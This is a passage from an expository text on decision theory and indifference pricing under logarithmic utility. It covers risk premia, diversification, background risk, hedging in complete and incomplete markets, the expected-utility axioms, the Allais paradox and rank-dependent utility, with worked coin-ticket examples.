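When ε is small, so is b, and the slope of u is enough to approximate the change in utility. The equation becomes E[u'(Y)·(εX − b)] ≈ 0, so

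b/ε ≈ E[u'(Y)·X] / E[u'(Y)].

If X is independent of Y, the average of u'(Y)·X equals the average of u'(Y) times the average of X. The average slope, E[u'(Y)], then cancels, leaving E[X]. A very small share of an independent payoff is therefore worth its average to any agent with a smooth utility function, however risk-averse the agent is.

The risk premium disappears for small shares because it is roughly proportional to the square of the share, ε. Pratt's approximation, ε²σ²/(2W), gives a premium of 12.5 for a whole ticket, 0.125 for a tenth and 0.00125 for a hundredth. Bernoulli also observed that the ordinary rule of averages stays approximately valid for games with insignificant stakes.

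If the payoff is not independent of the agent's other wealth, even a tiny share can be worth more or less than its average payoff. An agent who has 100 and already owns a heads ticket will have 200 after heads and 100 after tails. The slope of the logarithm is half as large at 200 as at 100, so a small gain after heads counts half as much as one after tails, and a tiny extra share of a heads ticket is worth only 33.33 per ticket. If the agent's existing ticket pays on tails instead, a tiny share of a heads ticket is worth 66.67 per ticket. This agent should pay up to 58.58 for a whole heads ticket, more than its average payoff of 50, because the two tickets together guarantee 100.

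### Spreading the risk

Instead of one whole ticket, an owner could have two half-tickets on separate coins, each paying 50 or nothing. The average payoff is still 50, but the chance of getting nothing falls from 1/2 to 1/4. The certainty equivalent for an owner with 100 in other wealth is

C = 200^(1/4) · 150^(1/2) · 100^(1/4) ≈ 145.65,

so the selling price is 45.65, compared with 41.42 for the whole ticket. A buyer with 100 should pay up to 43.57 instead of 38.20. Two independent halves have half the variance of one whole, which is why the risk premium falls by about half. Dividing the ticket among more coins would bring the price as close to 50 as one likes.

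Henderson and Hobson prove more generally that a buyer's price for a mixture of two payoffs is at least the same mixture of their separate prices. Here each whole ticket is worth 38.20 to the buyer, so half of each must together be worth at least 38.20. The two halves would be worth exactly 38.20 if both paid on heads of the same coin, and 50 if one paid on heads and the other on tails.

The gain is much larger when the total stake is large compared with wealth. An owner with 100 in other wealth should ask for at least 231.66 (23.17 per ticket) for ten tickets on the same coin, but at least 476.98 (47.70 per ticket) for ten tickets on separate coins. A buyer with 100 should pay almost all of it for the ten separate tickets, because the chance that all ten lose is only 1 in 1,024.

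Bernoulli recommended spreading risks in §16 of his paper. His example is Sempronius, who has 4,000 ducats' worth of goods at home and another 8,000 abroad that must come by sea. One ship in ten is lost. If all the foreign goods travel in one ship, they are worth

12,000^0.9 · 4,000^0.1 − 4,000 ≈ 6,751 ducats

to Sempronius. If he divides them equally between two ships, both arrive with probability 81%, one arrives with probability 18% and neither arrives with probability 1%. The goods are then worth

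12,000^0.81 · 8,000^0.18 · 4,000^0.01 − 4,000 ≈ 7,033 ducats.

Their value rises as he uses more ships, but never above 7,200, which is 90% of 8,000. With ten ships it would be about 7,173, so adding a second ship provides most of the benefit.

Sempronius should pay at most about 276 ducats to divide the cargo between two ships, slightly less than the 282 by which dividing it raises the value of the goods. To find this maximum, we treat the cost of the second ship like the price of a ticket and subtract it from his wealth in every outcome before taking the expected utility.

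Bernoulli gets his probabilities of 81%, 18% and 1% by assuming that the two ships' fates are independent. If the ships sailed together and a storm would sink both or neither, splitting the cargo would leave the value of the goods at 6,751.

### Risks the agent already has

Now suppose that the owner's other wealth is uncertain. It averages 100, but the owner will gain or lose 50 on the toss of a different coin. Economists call this a background risk. The owner keeps it whether or not they sell the ticket, so it belongs on both sides of the selling equation:

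½·ln(50 + S) + ½·ln(150 + S) = ¼·ln 50 + ½·ln 150 + ¼·ln 250.

The solution is S = 38.82, down from 41.42. A buyer with the same background risk should pay up to 31.62, down from 38.20. The background risk lowers the ticket's value even though it is fair and independent of the ticket.

An owner who sells the ticket receives S on top of either 50 or 150. The money also cushions the background risk, so they can accept less than the difference between their certainty equivalents with and without the ticket. That difference is 129.50 − 86.60 = 42.90, and using it as S would wrongly make it look as if the background risk raises the price.

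To see why the price falls, it helps to fold the background risk into the utility function. As Franke, Stapleton and Subrahmanyam (1999) explain in *Standard Risk Aversion and the Demand for Risky Assets*, an agent with a background risk Z acts like one with no background risk and the utility function v(w) = E[u(w + Z)]. Under log utility, the absolute risk aversion of v is

E[1/(w + Z)²] / E[1/(w + Z)].

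With a wealth of 100 and a background risk of ±50, the agent's effective absolute risk aversion is 1/60, so the agent is as cautious about small independent risks as someone with a riskless wealth of 60.

The same happens with any independent background risk whose average is zero or negative. The average of a square is at least the square of the average, so the ratio is at least E[1/(w + Z)]. By Jensen's inequality, this is at least 1/(w + E[Z]), which is at least 1/w because E[Z] is not positive. So v is more risk-averse than the logarithm at every level of wealth. By Pratt's result on comparing agents, an agent with utility v puts a lower price on every independent risky payoff.

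Gollier and Pratt (1996), in *Risk Vulnerability and the Tempering Effect of Background Risk*, call an agent "risk vulnerable" if an unfair background risk makes the agent more averse to any other independent risk. Not all risk-averse agents are risk vulnerable. The paper shows that a risk-vulnerable agent also invests less in risky assets after taking on such a background risk.

Log utility satisfies a stronger condition, which covers some background risks with a positive average. In *Standard Risk Aversion*, Kimball (1993) considered background risks that make a small loss of wealth more painful by raising the expected slope of utility. A utility function has standard risk aversion if every such background risk also makes any undesirable, independent risk more painful. Kimball proved that an increasing, concave utility function has this property exactly when absolute risk aversion and absolute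 prudence, −u'''(w)/u''(w), both fall as wealth rises. Log utility meets this condition because its absolute risk aversion is 1/w and its absolute prudence is 2/w.

Even a gamble that the agent welcomes can therefore reduce the ticket's price. Suppose the owner with 100 also has an even chance of losing 50 or gaining 110 on another coin. The geometric mean of 50 and 210 is 102.47, so the owner is glad to take this gamble. But the expected slope of log utility rises from 0.0100 to 0.0124, and the ticket's selling price falls to 38.81. A background gamble that can't lose money raises the price instead. If the owner has a second ticket on a separate coin, they should ask for at least 42.72 for the first one.

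Under exponential utility, an independent background risk Z has no effect on the price, because it multiplies both sides of the equation by the same factor, E[e^(−aZ)]. There is some evidence that people don't behave this way. *A test of risk vulnerability in the wider population* used two questions from a panel survey, and both gave strong evidence that risk aversion rises with background risk. However, it compared answers from different months, so other changes between those months could have contributed. Only one of the questions gave strong evidence that absolute risk aversion falls with wealth.

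### When a market trades the same risk

In all these cases the agent either keeps a risk or sells all of it. Now suppose anyone can trade claims on the same coin that determines the ticket's payoff, without fees or limits. A claim that pays 1 on heads costs 0.45, and one that pays 1 on tails costs 0.55. Buying one of each costs 1 and returns 1 for certain, so the interest rate is zero.

The buyer can trade these claims whether or not they buy the ticket. The buying equation therefore has to allow for the best possible trading on both sides:

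max E[u(W − B + X + T)] = max E[u(W + T)].

Here T is the profit or loss on the trades, and each maximum is over all the trades the agent could make. The owner's selling price S likewise solves max E[u(W + S + T)] = max E[u(W + X + T)]. According to Henderson and Hobson, Stewart Hodges and Anthony Neuberger were the first to extend certainty equivalents in this way, for investors who pay transaction costs.

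The price of the ticket is now exactly 45. An agent with wealth W can use the claims to reach any pair of outcomes, h after heads and t after tails, for which 0.45h + 0.55t = W. The ticket pays the same as 100 heads claims, so owning it adds 45 to what the agent can spend on such pairs, and paying 45 for it leaves the agent with the same choices as before. This doesn't depend on the agent's utility function, so every agent who prefers more money to less has a buying price and a selling price of 45, whatever their wealth, their other risks or their opinion of the coin. The price per ticket is also the same for any quantity, so ten tickets are worth 450.

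A log-utility agent with 100 and no ticket would buy about 20 heads claims, because they cost less than their expected payoff at even odds. This leaves the agent with 111.11 after heads and 90.91 after tails. If the agent buys the ticket for 45, selling about 80 heads claims leaves it with the same two amounts.

The market raises this agent's buying price from 38.20 to 45. It lowers the buying price of someone with 10,000 from 49.88 to 45. The richer agent still expects the ticket to pay 50 on average, but has no reason to pay more than the market price of 45.

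The price is wrong if trading is included in only one of the two cases being compared. Being able to trade the claims is worth 0.50 to the log-utility agent with 100, even without the ticket. Comparing "buy the ticket and trade" with "do neither" would therefore give a buying price of 45.50, which is 0.50 too high because it includes the value of a market the agent can already use.

Henderson and Hobson prove that in a complete market, where traders can reproduce every payoff, a payoff's indifference price always equals the cost of reproducing it. Trading costs weaken this result. If dealers sell heads claims for 0.47 but buy them for only 0.43, the ticket is worth between 43 and 47, and the exact value again depends on the agent.

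### A hedge that sometimes fails

Usually the agent can trade something related to the payoff but not the payoff itself. For example, an executive paid in stock options may not be allowed to trade the company's shares, but can still trade a market index.

Suppose that nobody trades claims on the ticket's coin, but people do trade claims on an event A, which happens 80% of the time when the coin lands heads and 20% of the time when it lands tails. A has a probability of one half, and a claim that pays 1 if it happens costs 0.50.

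These claims are fair bets, so a log-utility agent with 100 would not trade them without the ticket, and the right side of the buying equation is ln 100. With the ticket, the agent should bet some amount y against A, gaining y if A does not happen and losing y if it does. There are four possible outcomes.

| Coin | Event A | Probability | Final wealth | At the best y and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
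| Heads | happens | 40% | 200 − B − y | 137.72 |
| Heads | does not happen | 10% | 200 − B + y | 180.00 |
| Tails | happens | 10% | 100 − B − y | 37.72 |
| Tails | does not happen | 40% | 100 − B + y | 80.00 |

The buying price is the value of B at which the expected logarithm, maximized over y, equals ln 100. The hedge raises this price from 38.20 to 41.14, with y = 21.14.

This is only a quarter of the way to 50, which the ticket would be worth if A always matched the coin. The hedge helps in the two likely cases, but if the coin lands tails and A happens, the agent loses both bets and has 37.72, compared with 61.80 after a loss with no hedge. A bet of 30 would reduce the variance of final wealth the most, but the agent should bet only about 21 because log utility gives so much weight to the worst outcome.

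Ruling out riskless profit only places the price between 0 and 100, because all four outcomes are possible. The log-utility agent should pay at most 41.14 for the ticket and issue it for no less than 58.86, which is a much narrower range. *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences* (Rudloff and Ulus, 2020) gives this narrowing as a reason why indifference prices matter in incomplete markets, where traders can't reproduce every payoff.

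### The marginal price under log utility

For a very small share of a payoff, log utility gives a simple formula even in an incomplete market. The formula uses the growth-optimal portfolio, the combination of traded assets that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. *Pricing and Valuation under the Real-World Measure* (2013) defines it for continuous trading as the strategy the logarithm of whose value has the highest drift at every moment. A log-utility agent whose wealth W is all in traded assets will hold this portfolio and end with W·F, where F is the factor by which the portfolio multiplies wealth.

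Adding a tiny share of X could make the agent adjust these holdings a little. But near the best portfolio, small adjustments have no first-order effect on expected utility. The earlier formula for a small share therefore still applies, with Y = W·F and slope 1/(W·F):

price per unit = E[X/F] / E[1/F].

If cash pays no interest, E[1/F] is 1, because otherwise the agent could gain by moving a little money into or out of cash. The price per unit is then

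E[X/F],

the average payoff after dividing each outcome by the growth of the portfolio. Wealth has cancelled, so this price is the same for all such log-utility agents. Henderson and Hobson derive the corresponding formula for general utility functions, with the slope of utility at the agent's best final wealth in place of 1/F. *Ramsey Rule with Progressive Utility in Long Term Yield Curves Modeling* (2014) calls the result the Davis price, after the mathematician Mark Davis.

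The formula agrees with the earlier results. When claims on the ticket's own coin cost 0.45 and 0.55, F is 1.111 after heads and 0.909 after tails, so the price is ½ · 100/1.111 = 45. If X is independent of everything in the market, E[X/F] = E[X]·E[1/F] = E[X], so a small share is again worth its average payoff.

A payoff that the agent can partly hedge takes on part of the market's discount. Suppose that claims on A cost 0.45 instead of 0.50, and claims against it cost 0.55. F is now 1.111 if A happens and 0.909 if it doesn't. The ticket pays 100 with A 40% of the time and without A 10% of the time, so a small share of it is worth

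0.4 · 100/1.111 + 0.1 · 100/0.909 = 36 + 11 = 47

per ticket. Agents with other smooth utility functions would agree, provided they have no other risks outside the market, because trading at the same prices brings the slopes of their utility into the same ratio. Henderson and Hobson report a similar result by Ioannis Karatzas and Steven Kou for a continuous-time market with one traded asset and a related one that nobody can trade.

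For larger quantities, the price per unit falls below the marginal price. Henderson and Hobson describe an expansion for power utility in that continuous-time market. The first correction to the total price is proportional to the square of the quantity and inversely proportional to wealth, and it depends only on the risk that the agent can't hedge. In the coin example with fair claims on A, the hedge can remove 36% of the ticket's variance, so the premium for a tenth of a ticket falls from 0.125 to about 0.08.

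An exact price under log utility is harder to find. The side of the equation without the payoff is easy, because the agent simply holds the growth-optimal portfolio. The other side usually needs a numerical search like the one for y and B. Ellanskaya and Vostrikova (2013), in *Utility Maximisation and Utility Indifference Price for Exponential Semi-Martingale Models*, do obtain explicit equations, but for an investor who trades already knowing how the non-traded risk will turn out. Their buying equation is the same as the one with no market at all:

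E[ln(W + X − B)] = ln W.

This investor has nothing left to hedge when trading begins, and trading profits add the same amount to expected log utility with or without the payoff. The equation would give a price of 38.20 for the ticket. It does not apply to someone who has to hedge before the toss, for whom the price in the example is 41.14.

### Why the literature prefers exponential utility

Most explicit formulas for indifference prices with trading use exponential utility, because wealth cancels from both sides. In the example with fair claims on A, an exponential-utility agent with a = 0.01 has an expected utility that depends on y only through

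e^(ay)·(0.4e⁻¹ + 0.1) + e^(−ay)·(0.1e⁻¹ + 0.4).

The agent minimizes this sum. Its smallest value is 0.657, which is twice the square root of the product of the two brackets. The price is therefore −100·ln 0.657 ≈ 41.99, and finding it takes no search. In the continuous-time market with one traded asset, Henderson and Hobson's formula is almost the same as the one for exponential utility without trading, except that it multiplies a by the share of the risk that the agent can't hedge and adjusts the probabilities so that the traded asset is a fair bet.

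Exponential utility is convenient, but the price it gives doesn't depend on the investor's wealth. Lorig (2026), in *An Introduction to Financial Derivatives*, works through a case in which a stock costs 100 and ends at 130, 110 or 90 with equal chance, while cash earns 10%. An option pays 20 if the stock ends at 130 and nothing otherwise. An exponential-utility investor with a = 0.1 should sell half a share as a hedge and pay up to 4.97 for the option, at any wealth. The same calculation under log utility gives 4.98 for an investor with wealth of 10 and 5.97 for one with wealth of 100.

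Lorig's statement that an indifference price exists for any claim is true of his example but not in general. Henderson and Hobson show that under exponential utility, no finite price is enough to compensate the issuer of a call option on a stock the issuer can't trade, if the stock's price has the usual lognormal distribution. A log-utility agent should also refuse to issue a payoff that has no upper limit and that they can't hedge, because they could lose everything whatever price they charged.

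## How do certainty equivalents fit into expected-utility theory?

Bernoulli averaged utilities, whereas earlier theorists had averaged prizes, but he gave little argument for averaging at all. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern provided one by proving that an agent whose preferences meet a few conditions must rank gambles as if by expected utility.

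### The axioms and what they deliver

Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, lists five such conditions, or axioms, for preferences between gambles with known probabilities:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if one gamble is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
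- Continuity: if one gamble is better than a second, and the second better than a third, then some chance of the first, with the third otherwise, is exactly as good as the second.
- Independence: if one gamble is at least as good as another, it stays so when both are mixed with the same chance of the same third gamble.
- Reduction: only the final probabilities of the outcomes matter, however many stages produce them.

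These axioms let us measure utility as a probability. Suppose a final wealth of 100 has a utility of 0 and a wealth of 200 has a utility of 1. By continuity, there is a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having 150 for certain and a gamble that gives 200 with probability p and 100 otherwise. The utility of 150 is this p. For an agent with log utility, p is ln 1.5/ln 2, or about 0.585.

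Suppose a gamble leaves the agent with 150 or 100 with equal chance. Independence lets us replace the 150 with the gamble the agent finds equally good, a 0.585 chance of 200 and otherwise 100. Reduction then combines the two stages into a single gamble with a ½ · 0.585 ≈ 0.292 chance of 200 and otherwise 100. Every gamble with payoffs between 100 and 200 can be reduced to a chance of 200 in this way. That chance is the gamble's expected utility, and the agent prefers the gamble with the higher chance.

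Stefánsson stresses that utilities only describe an agent's preferences and need not correspond to anything the agent recognises. Bernoulli took utility to be the good that money does a person, and thought the person's choices followed from it, but both interpretations give the same prices.

Completeness is perhaps the most doubtful of the five. Stefánsson quotes Robert Aumann, who found it hard to accept even as an ideal because it covers some choices that nobody will ever face. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports that many philosophers deny that rationality requires it, though most decision theorists want preferences that could be completed without violating the other axioms. An owner with incomplete preferences may have a range of prices at which they prefer neither selling the ticket nor keeping it.

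The continuity axiom rules out a utility of minus infinity, because no mix of such an outcome with 200 would be as good as 100. Log utility is minus infinity at zero wealth, so it satisfies the axioms only if zero wealth is not a possible outcome.

### Money values for arbitrary numbers

The choice of 0 and 1 for the two reference points was arbitrary. Any other choice replaces u with v = αu + β, where α is positive, and the axioms determine u up to such a transformation. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, differing in their zero and in the size of a degree.

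The certainty equivalent doesn't change, because α and β cancel from both sides of its definition, just as the constants in Bernoulli's formula did. For the owner with 100 and the ticket that pays 100 or nothing, expected utility is 4.95 when u(w) = ln w. If we rescale utility to be 0 at a wealth of 100 and 1 at 200, expected utility is 0.5. Neither number can be interpreted without knowing its scale, but both correspond to a guaranteed wealth of 141.42.

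A nonlinear change to the utility function does alter C. Raising e to the power of log utility gives u(w) = w, which ranks certain amounts in the same order but raises the ticket's certainty equivalent to 150. We therefore can't infer an agent's risk aversion from its choices between certain amounts.

Because u rises with wealth, one gamble has a higher expected utility than another exactly when it has a higher C. At a given wealth, selling prices rank gambles in the same order, since S is C minus a constant. An agent who obeys the axioms can therefore choose between two free tickets by asking which one they would charge more to sell.

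People in experiments often break this rule, and Lewandowski shows how a dealer could exploit them. Suppose an agent prefers one ticket to another but would sell the preferred one for 25 and the other for no less than 30. The dealer buys the preferred ticket for 25 and offers the other for 26, which the agent accepts because they value it at about 30. The agent then pays a little more to swap it for the ticket they prefer. They now have their original ticket but less money, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

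### Which averages come from a utility function?

One can also start from the prices. Suppose an agent uses some rule to assign a sure amount to every gamble. When are those amounts the certainty equivalents given by some utility function?

Andrey Kolmogorov and Mitio Nagumo answered this independently in 1930 for outcomes with equal weights. Bruno de Finetti extended the answer to unequal probabilities in 1931. According to *What Does the "Mean" Really Mean?* (2020), he was trying to connect means with certainty equivalents. Muliere and Parmigiani (1993), in *Utility and Means in the 1930s*, trace how this work anticipated later theories of rational choice.

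*Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) states the theorem for gambles with finitely many outcomes. The rule must meet these conditions:

1. A certain amount is worth itself, and a gamble between two different amounts is worth something strictly between them.
2. The value of a mixture changes without jumps as its probabilities change.
3. Replacing any part of a gamble by that part's certainty equivalent leaves the value of the whole unchanged.

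Then there is a continuous function u, always rising or always falling, for which

C = u⁻¹(p₁·u(x₁) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)),

where u⁻¹ turns utility back into money. Again u is fixed up to scale and origin. If u is a straight line, C is the ordinary average, and if u is the logarithm, C is the geometric mean.

As before, the proof fixes a low amount and a high amount. By the first two conditions, every amount x in between is the certainty equivalent of a gamble that pays the high amount with some probability u(x) and the low amount otherwise. The third condition, used in reverse, lets us replace each outcome of any gamble with an equivalent gamble of this kind. The result pays the high amount with probability equal to the average of u over the original outcomes. The certainty equivalent C is the amount whose u equals that average.

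The rule satisfies completeness and transitivity because it assigns a number to every gamble, and numbers can always be ranked. *Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms* (Principi, Wakker and Wang, 2023) states the third condition, independence, as the requirement that a certainty equivalent can stand in for a gamble in any mixture. If two gambles are equally good, they have the same certainty equivalent. Replacing either gamble with that certainty equivalent in a given mixture produces the same result, so the two original mixtures must be equally good as well.

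For an example with two stages, take a log-utility agent with 100. A first coin toss gives them either 300 in cash or the 100-or-nothing ticket, which a second toss then settles. Final wealth is 400 with probability 1/2, and 200 or 100 with probability 1/4 each, so

C = 400^(1/2) · 200^(1/4) · 100^(1/4) ≈ 237.84.

To use replacement, the agent values the ticket first. With 100 in other wealth, its certainty equivalent is 141.42, so the first toss becomes an even chance of 400 or 141.42. The geometric mean is √(400 · 141.42) ≈ 237.84, as before. Using the ticket's average of 150 instead would give 244.95, which is too high. An agent with log utility can therefore price a long chain of gambles by working backwards one stage at a time.

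An agent can replace a payoff with its certainty equivalent when the payoffs are alternatives to each other, but can't add up the separate prices of payoffs received together. An owner with 100 and two tickets that each pay 100 on separate coin flips has a certainty equivalent of 186.12, so the pair is worth 86.12, more than twice the 41.42 that one ticket is worth alone. To work backwards here, the owner must value the second ticket at a wealth of 200, in case the first one wins, and again at 100, in case it loses.

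Some sensible-looking rules fail the third condition. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) discusses weighted averages of two exponential certainty equivalents, one for a risk-averse agent and one for a risk-loving agent. With equal weights and coefficients of 0.01 and −0.01, the 100-or-nothing ticket is worth 37.99 to the first agent and 62.01 to the second, so the rule assigns it a value of 50 and ranks it above a certain 49. But if a coin toss pays 1,000 on heads and either the ticket or the 49 on tails, the rule assigns the toss a value of 519.0 with the ticket and 524.5 with the 49, so the ranking reverses. The chance of winning 1,000 makes the risk-loving agent's certainty equivalent nearly the same in both cases, so the risk-averse agent's certainty equivalent determines the ranking.

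### Why buying prices can rank tickets differently

An agent's selling prices rank gambles in the same order as its preferences, but its buying prices may not. A log-utility agent with wealth 20 would rather be given X, the 100-or-nothing ticket, than Y, the safer ticket, which pays 40 with probability 3/4. Yet the agent should pay up to 17.86 for Y and only 16.15 for X.

To find where this happens, start with the wealth at which the two tickets are equally good gifts:

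(W + 100)^(1/2) · W^(1/2) = (W + 40)^(3/4) · W^(1/4).

Raising both sides to the fourth power and dividing by W gives W(W + 100)² = (W + 40)³. The cubes cancel when multiplied out, which leaves

W² + 65W − 800 = 0.

The only positive solution is W ≈ 10.58. Agents poorer than this would rather be given Y, and richer agents would rather be given X. At W ≈ 10.58, both tickets have a selling price of 23.63.

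The buying prices cross at a higher wealth than the selling prices do. The identity S(W) = B(W + S(W)) implies that an agent with wealth 10.58 + 23.63 = 34.21 should pay up to 23.63 for either ticket. This is the only crossing, because equal buying prices imply equal selling prices at the wealth left after paying, and the selling prices are equal only at 10.58. So at wealth between 10.58 and 34.21, the agent prefers X as a gift but has a higher buying price for Y. Lewandowski finds the same pattern for a relative risk aversion of 2, where the range runs from 50 to 75.

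This is not a contradiction, because paying for a ticket reduces the agent's remaining wealth. At a price of 17, the agent with 20 would have only 3 left, and at a wealth of 3 they prefer Y. Buying Y at that price is worth 22.10 for certain, while buying X is worth only 17.58, less than the 20 they have now. If both tickets cost 5, the agent keeps 15, which is above 10.58, and should buy X. A shopper should therefore compare certainty equivalents after paying the actual prices, since the ticket with the higher buying price can be the worse choice.

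A dealer can't exploit the difference if the agent judges each trade by the certainty equivalent of everything they own. Suppose the dealer sells Y to the agent for 17.86 and then offers to exchange it for X, hoping to collect a fee. The agent now has Y and 2.14 in cash, which together have a certainty equivalent of 20. Swapping Y for X would reduce that to 14.78, so the agent refuses. More generally, an agent who accepts only trades that don't lower this certainty equivalent can't end up with their original holdings and less money, because that position has a lower certainty equivalent than the one they started with.

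### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two pairs of options that make many people break the independence axiom. In a common version, the first pair is:

- 1A: 1 million for certain.
- 1B: 5 million with probability 10%, 1 million with probability 89%, nothing with probability 1%.

The second pair is:

- 2A: 1 million with probability 11%, otherwise nothing.
- 2B: 5 million with probability 10%, otherwise nothing.

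Many people choose 1A and 2B. In each pair, both options have an 89% chance of giving the same result, a million in the first pair and nothing in the second. In the remaining 11% of cases, option A gives a million for certain, and option B gives a 10-in-11 chance of 5 million.

Let s be the sure payment that the person finds as good as this 10-in-11 gamble, and replace the gamble with s. Option 1B becomes an 89% chance of a million and an 11% chance of s, so anyone who prefers 1A must have an s below a million. Option 2B becomes an 11% chance of s, so anyone who prefers 2B to 2A must have an s above a million. Since s can't be both, the replacement has either made 2B worse, if s is below a million, or made 1B better, if s is above a million.

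No utility function fits both choices. A log-utility agent picks the B option both times if their other wealth is more than 1,000,000/5¹⁰, or about 0.10, and the A option both times if it is less.

### Certainty equivalents without expected utility

Someone who chooses 1A and 2B may still have a certainty equivalent for every gamble. This requires only that, for each gamble, some sure amount is exactly as good, and that more money is better than less.

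Rank-dependent utility is a well-known rule of this kind. Eeckhoudt and Laeven (2016), in *Dual Moments and Risk Attitudes*, describe it as expected utility with a weighting function, h, applied to cumulative probabilities. One ranks the outcomes from worst to best. The weight of an outcome is h of the probability of doing that badly or worse, minus h of the probability of doing strictly worse. With these weights w₁, …, wₙ in place of probabilities,

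C = u⁻¹(w₁·u(W + x₁) + … + wₙ·u(W + xₙ)).

If h(p) = p, this is expected utility. If u is a straight line, it is Menahem Yaari's "dual theory", in which risk aversion comes entirely from the weights.

With log utility and h(p) = √p, a function chosen here for easy arithmetic, losing on the 100-or-nothing ticket has a weight of √½ ≈ 0.707 and winning has the remaining 0.293. An owner with 100 has a certainty equivalent of 100^0.707 · 200^0.293 ≈ 122.51, so the selling price is 22.51, compared with 41.42 under expected log utility. The agent is cautious both because extra money matters less to the rich and because bad outcomes get extra weight. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) remarks that risk-averse preferences famously violate independence. This is true of the caution that comes from the weights, but concave utility alone does not violate independence.

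The same rule produces Allais's pattern. These are selling prices for an owner with 100,000 in other wealth:

| Option | Expected log utility | Rank-dependent rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1B | 1,152,000 | 836,000 |
| 2A | 30,200 | 14,500 |
| 2B | 48,200 | 22,400 |

The rank-dependent agent values the 10-in-11 gamble on its own at about 1,459,000. Replacing the gamble with that sum inside 1B would raise the value of 1B from 836,000 to 1,022,000, which is more than the certain million. The replacement fails because the weights depend on the whole gamble. The 1% chance of getting nothing from 1B has a weight of 10%, ten times its probability. In the 10-in-11 gamble, the 9% chance of getting nothing has a weight of 30%, about three times its probability.

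An agent who doesn't know the probabilities can also have an indifference price. Giammarino and Barrieu (2012), in *Indifference Pricing with Uncertainty Averse Preferences*, study a family of rules that includes one by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, in which the agent considers several sets of probabilities and uses the one that gives the lowest expected utility. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is between 40% and 60%, and a log-utility agent has 100 plus a ticket that pays 100 on heads. Under this rule, the agent values the ticket as if heads had a 40% chance, so the selling price is 100 · 2^0.4 − 100 ≈ 31.95. A tails ticket has the same selling price because the chance of tails could also be as low as 40%.

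If a fair coin decides which of the two tickets the owner gets, the chance of winning is exactly one half, whatever the other coin's bias, so this arrangement is worth 41.42. Under replacement, however, a toss between two tickets worth 31.95 each would also be worth 31.95. Independence fails because the fair toss hedges against not knowing the bias. Principi and colleagues prove that if replacement holds whenever the gambles in a mixture pay off in opposite circumstances, as these two tickets do, then, given their other axioms, it holds for all mixtures and the agent maximizes expected utility.

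### Is independence a requirement of rationality?

According to Gustafsson's *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, the main objection to such a requirement is that it would condemn two sorts of preferences that seem reasonable. One is Allais's. The other, named after Daniel Ellsberg, is a preference for betting on known probabilities over unknown ones, like that of the owner who doesn't know the coin's bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) distinguishes how people are disposed to choose from how they ought to, so the fact that many people have such preferences doesn't settle whether the preferences are reasonable. But many people who understand the axiom still see nothing wrong with choosing 1A and 2B. A guaranteed million has an attraction that disappears when the chance of winning anything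 is about one in ten.

Defenders can answer that winning nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than winning nothing in 2B, because the agent also feels regret. If the two count as different outcomes, the choices no longer violate independence. But utility would then depend on what else the agent could have had as well as on final wealth, and the formulas for S and B would no longer apply as they stand. Also, if outcomes can always be redescribed to save the axiom, very few choices could violate it.

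Independence can conflict with other plausible principles when some outcomes are not comparable. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* considers the principle that one gamble is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. Given some modest assumptions, this principle contradicts independence if outcomes differ in several respects that the agent can't always weigh against each other. The problem doesn't arise for a ticket that pays only money, since any two amounts of money are comparable.

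The direct argument for independence is that the possible results of a gamble never occur together. Tea can make a biscuit taste better, but a million that the agent would have won on another draw doesn't make the prize they actually get more valuable. Stefánsson's version is that preferences between two gambles should depend only on the features in which they differ. Someone who cares about the riskiness of the gamble as a whole will reject this premise, so the argument is unlikely to persuade them.

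The argument is stronger if the agent makes the choices in sequence. Suppose the rank-dependent agent with 100,000 owns option 1B. They would pay 10,000 to exchange it for 1A, which is worth 164,000 more to them. A draw then reveals whether the 89% chance has come up. If it has, they receive their million. If it hasn't, they are still due a million for certain, but a dealer offers to replace it with the 10-in-11 gamble for another 10,000. They accept, because they value that gamble at well over a million. They have paid 10,000 or 20,000, depending on the draw, for the payoffs of 1B, which they had at the start. An expected-utility agent never pays for both exchanges, because the draw doesn't change which of the two options they prefer.

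The agent can avoid the loss in two ways. They can foresee that they would accept the second exchange, and so refuse to pay for the first. This leaves them with 1B although they prefer 1A, and they would pay to have the dealer's second offer withdrawn. Or they can be resolute, which means buying 1A and then turning down the second exchange because that was the plan. A resolute agent loses nothing, so the sequence doesn't prove that breaking independence is irrational.

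Resoluteness complicates pricing. After the draw, the resolute agent refuses a gamble that someone with the same wealth and tastes would pay for, even though the two differ only in a chance that has already passed. To price a ticket, the resolute agent needs to know every gamble that led up to the offer, whereas an agent who satisfies independence needs only their current wealth, the payoffs still to come and a utility function. The axioms don't determine whether that function should be the logarithm.

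## Should the utility function be logarithmic?

An agent who uses the logarithm needs some reason for it beyond the axioms. For the ticket that pays 100 or nothing, four common choices give these selling prices:

| Utility function | Relative risk aversion | W = 10 | W = 100 | W = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| √w | ½ | 36.58 | 45.71 | 49.94 |
| ln w | 1 | 23.17 | 41.42 | 49.88 |
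| −1/w | 2 | 8.33 | 33.33 | 49.75 |

The choice of utility function hardly matters to an owner with 10,000, whose four prices lie within 0.25 of one another. For an owner with 100, switching from the logarithm to −1/w lowers the price by about 8, nearly as much as switching from risk neutrality to the logarithm. Buying prices at that wealth differ even more: 50, 43.75, 38.20 and 29.29.

### The argument from scale

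Under log utility, only ratios of wealth matter, so the utility gained from a gamble stays the same if wealth and payoff both grow tenfold. No other utility function has this property. To have it, u must satisfy

u(λy) − u(λw) = u(y) − u(w)

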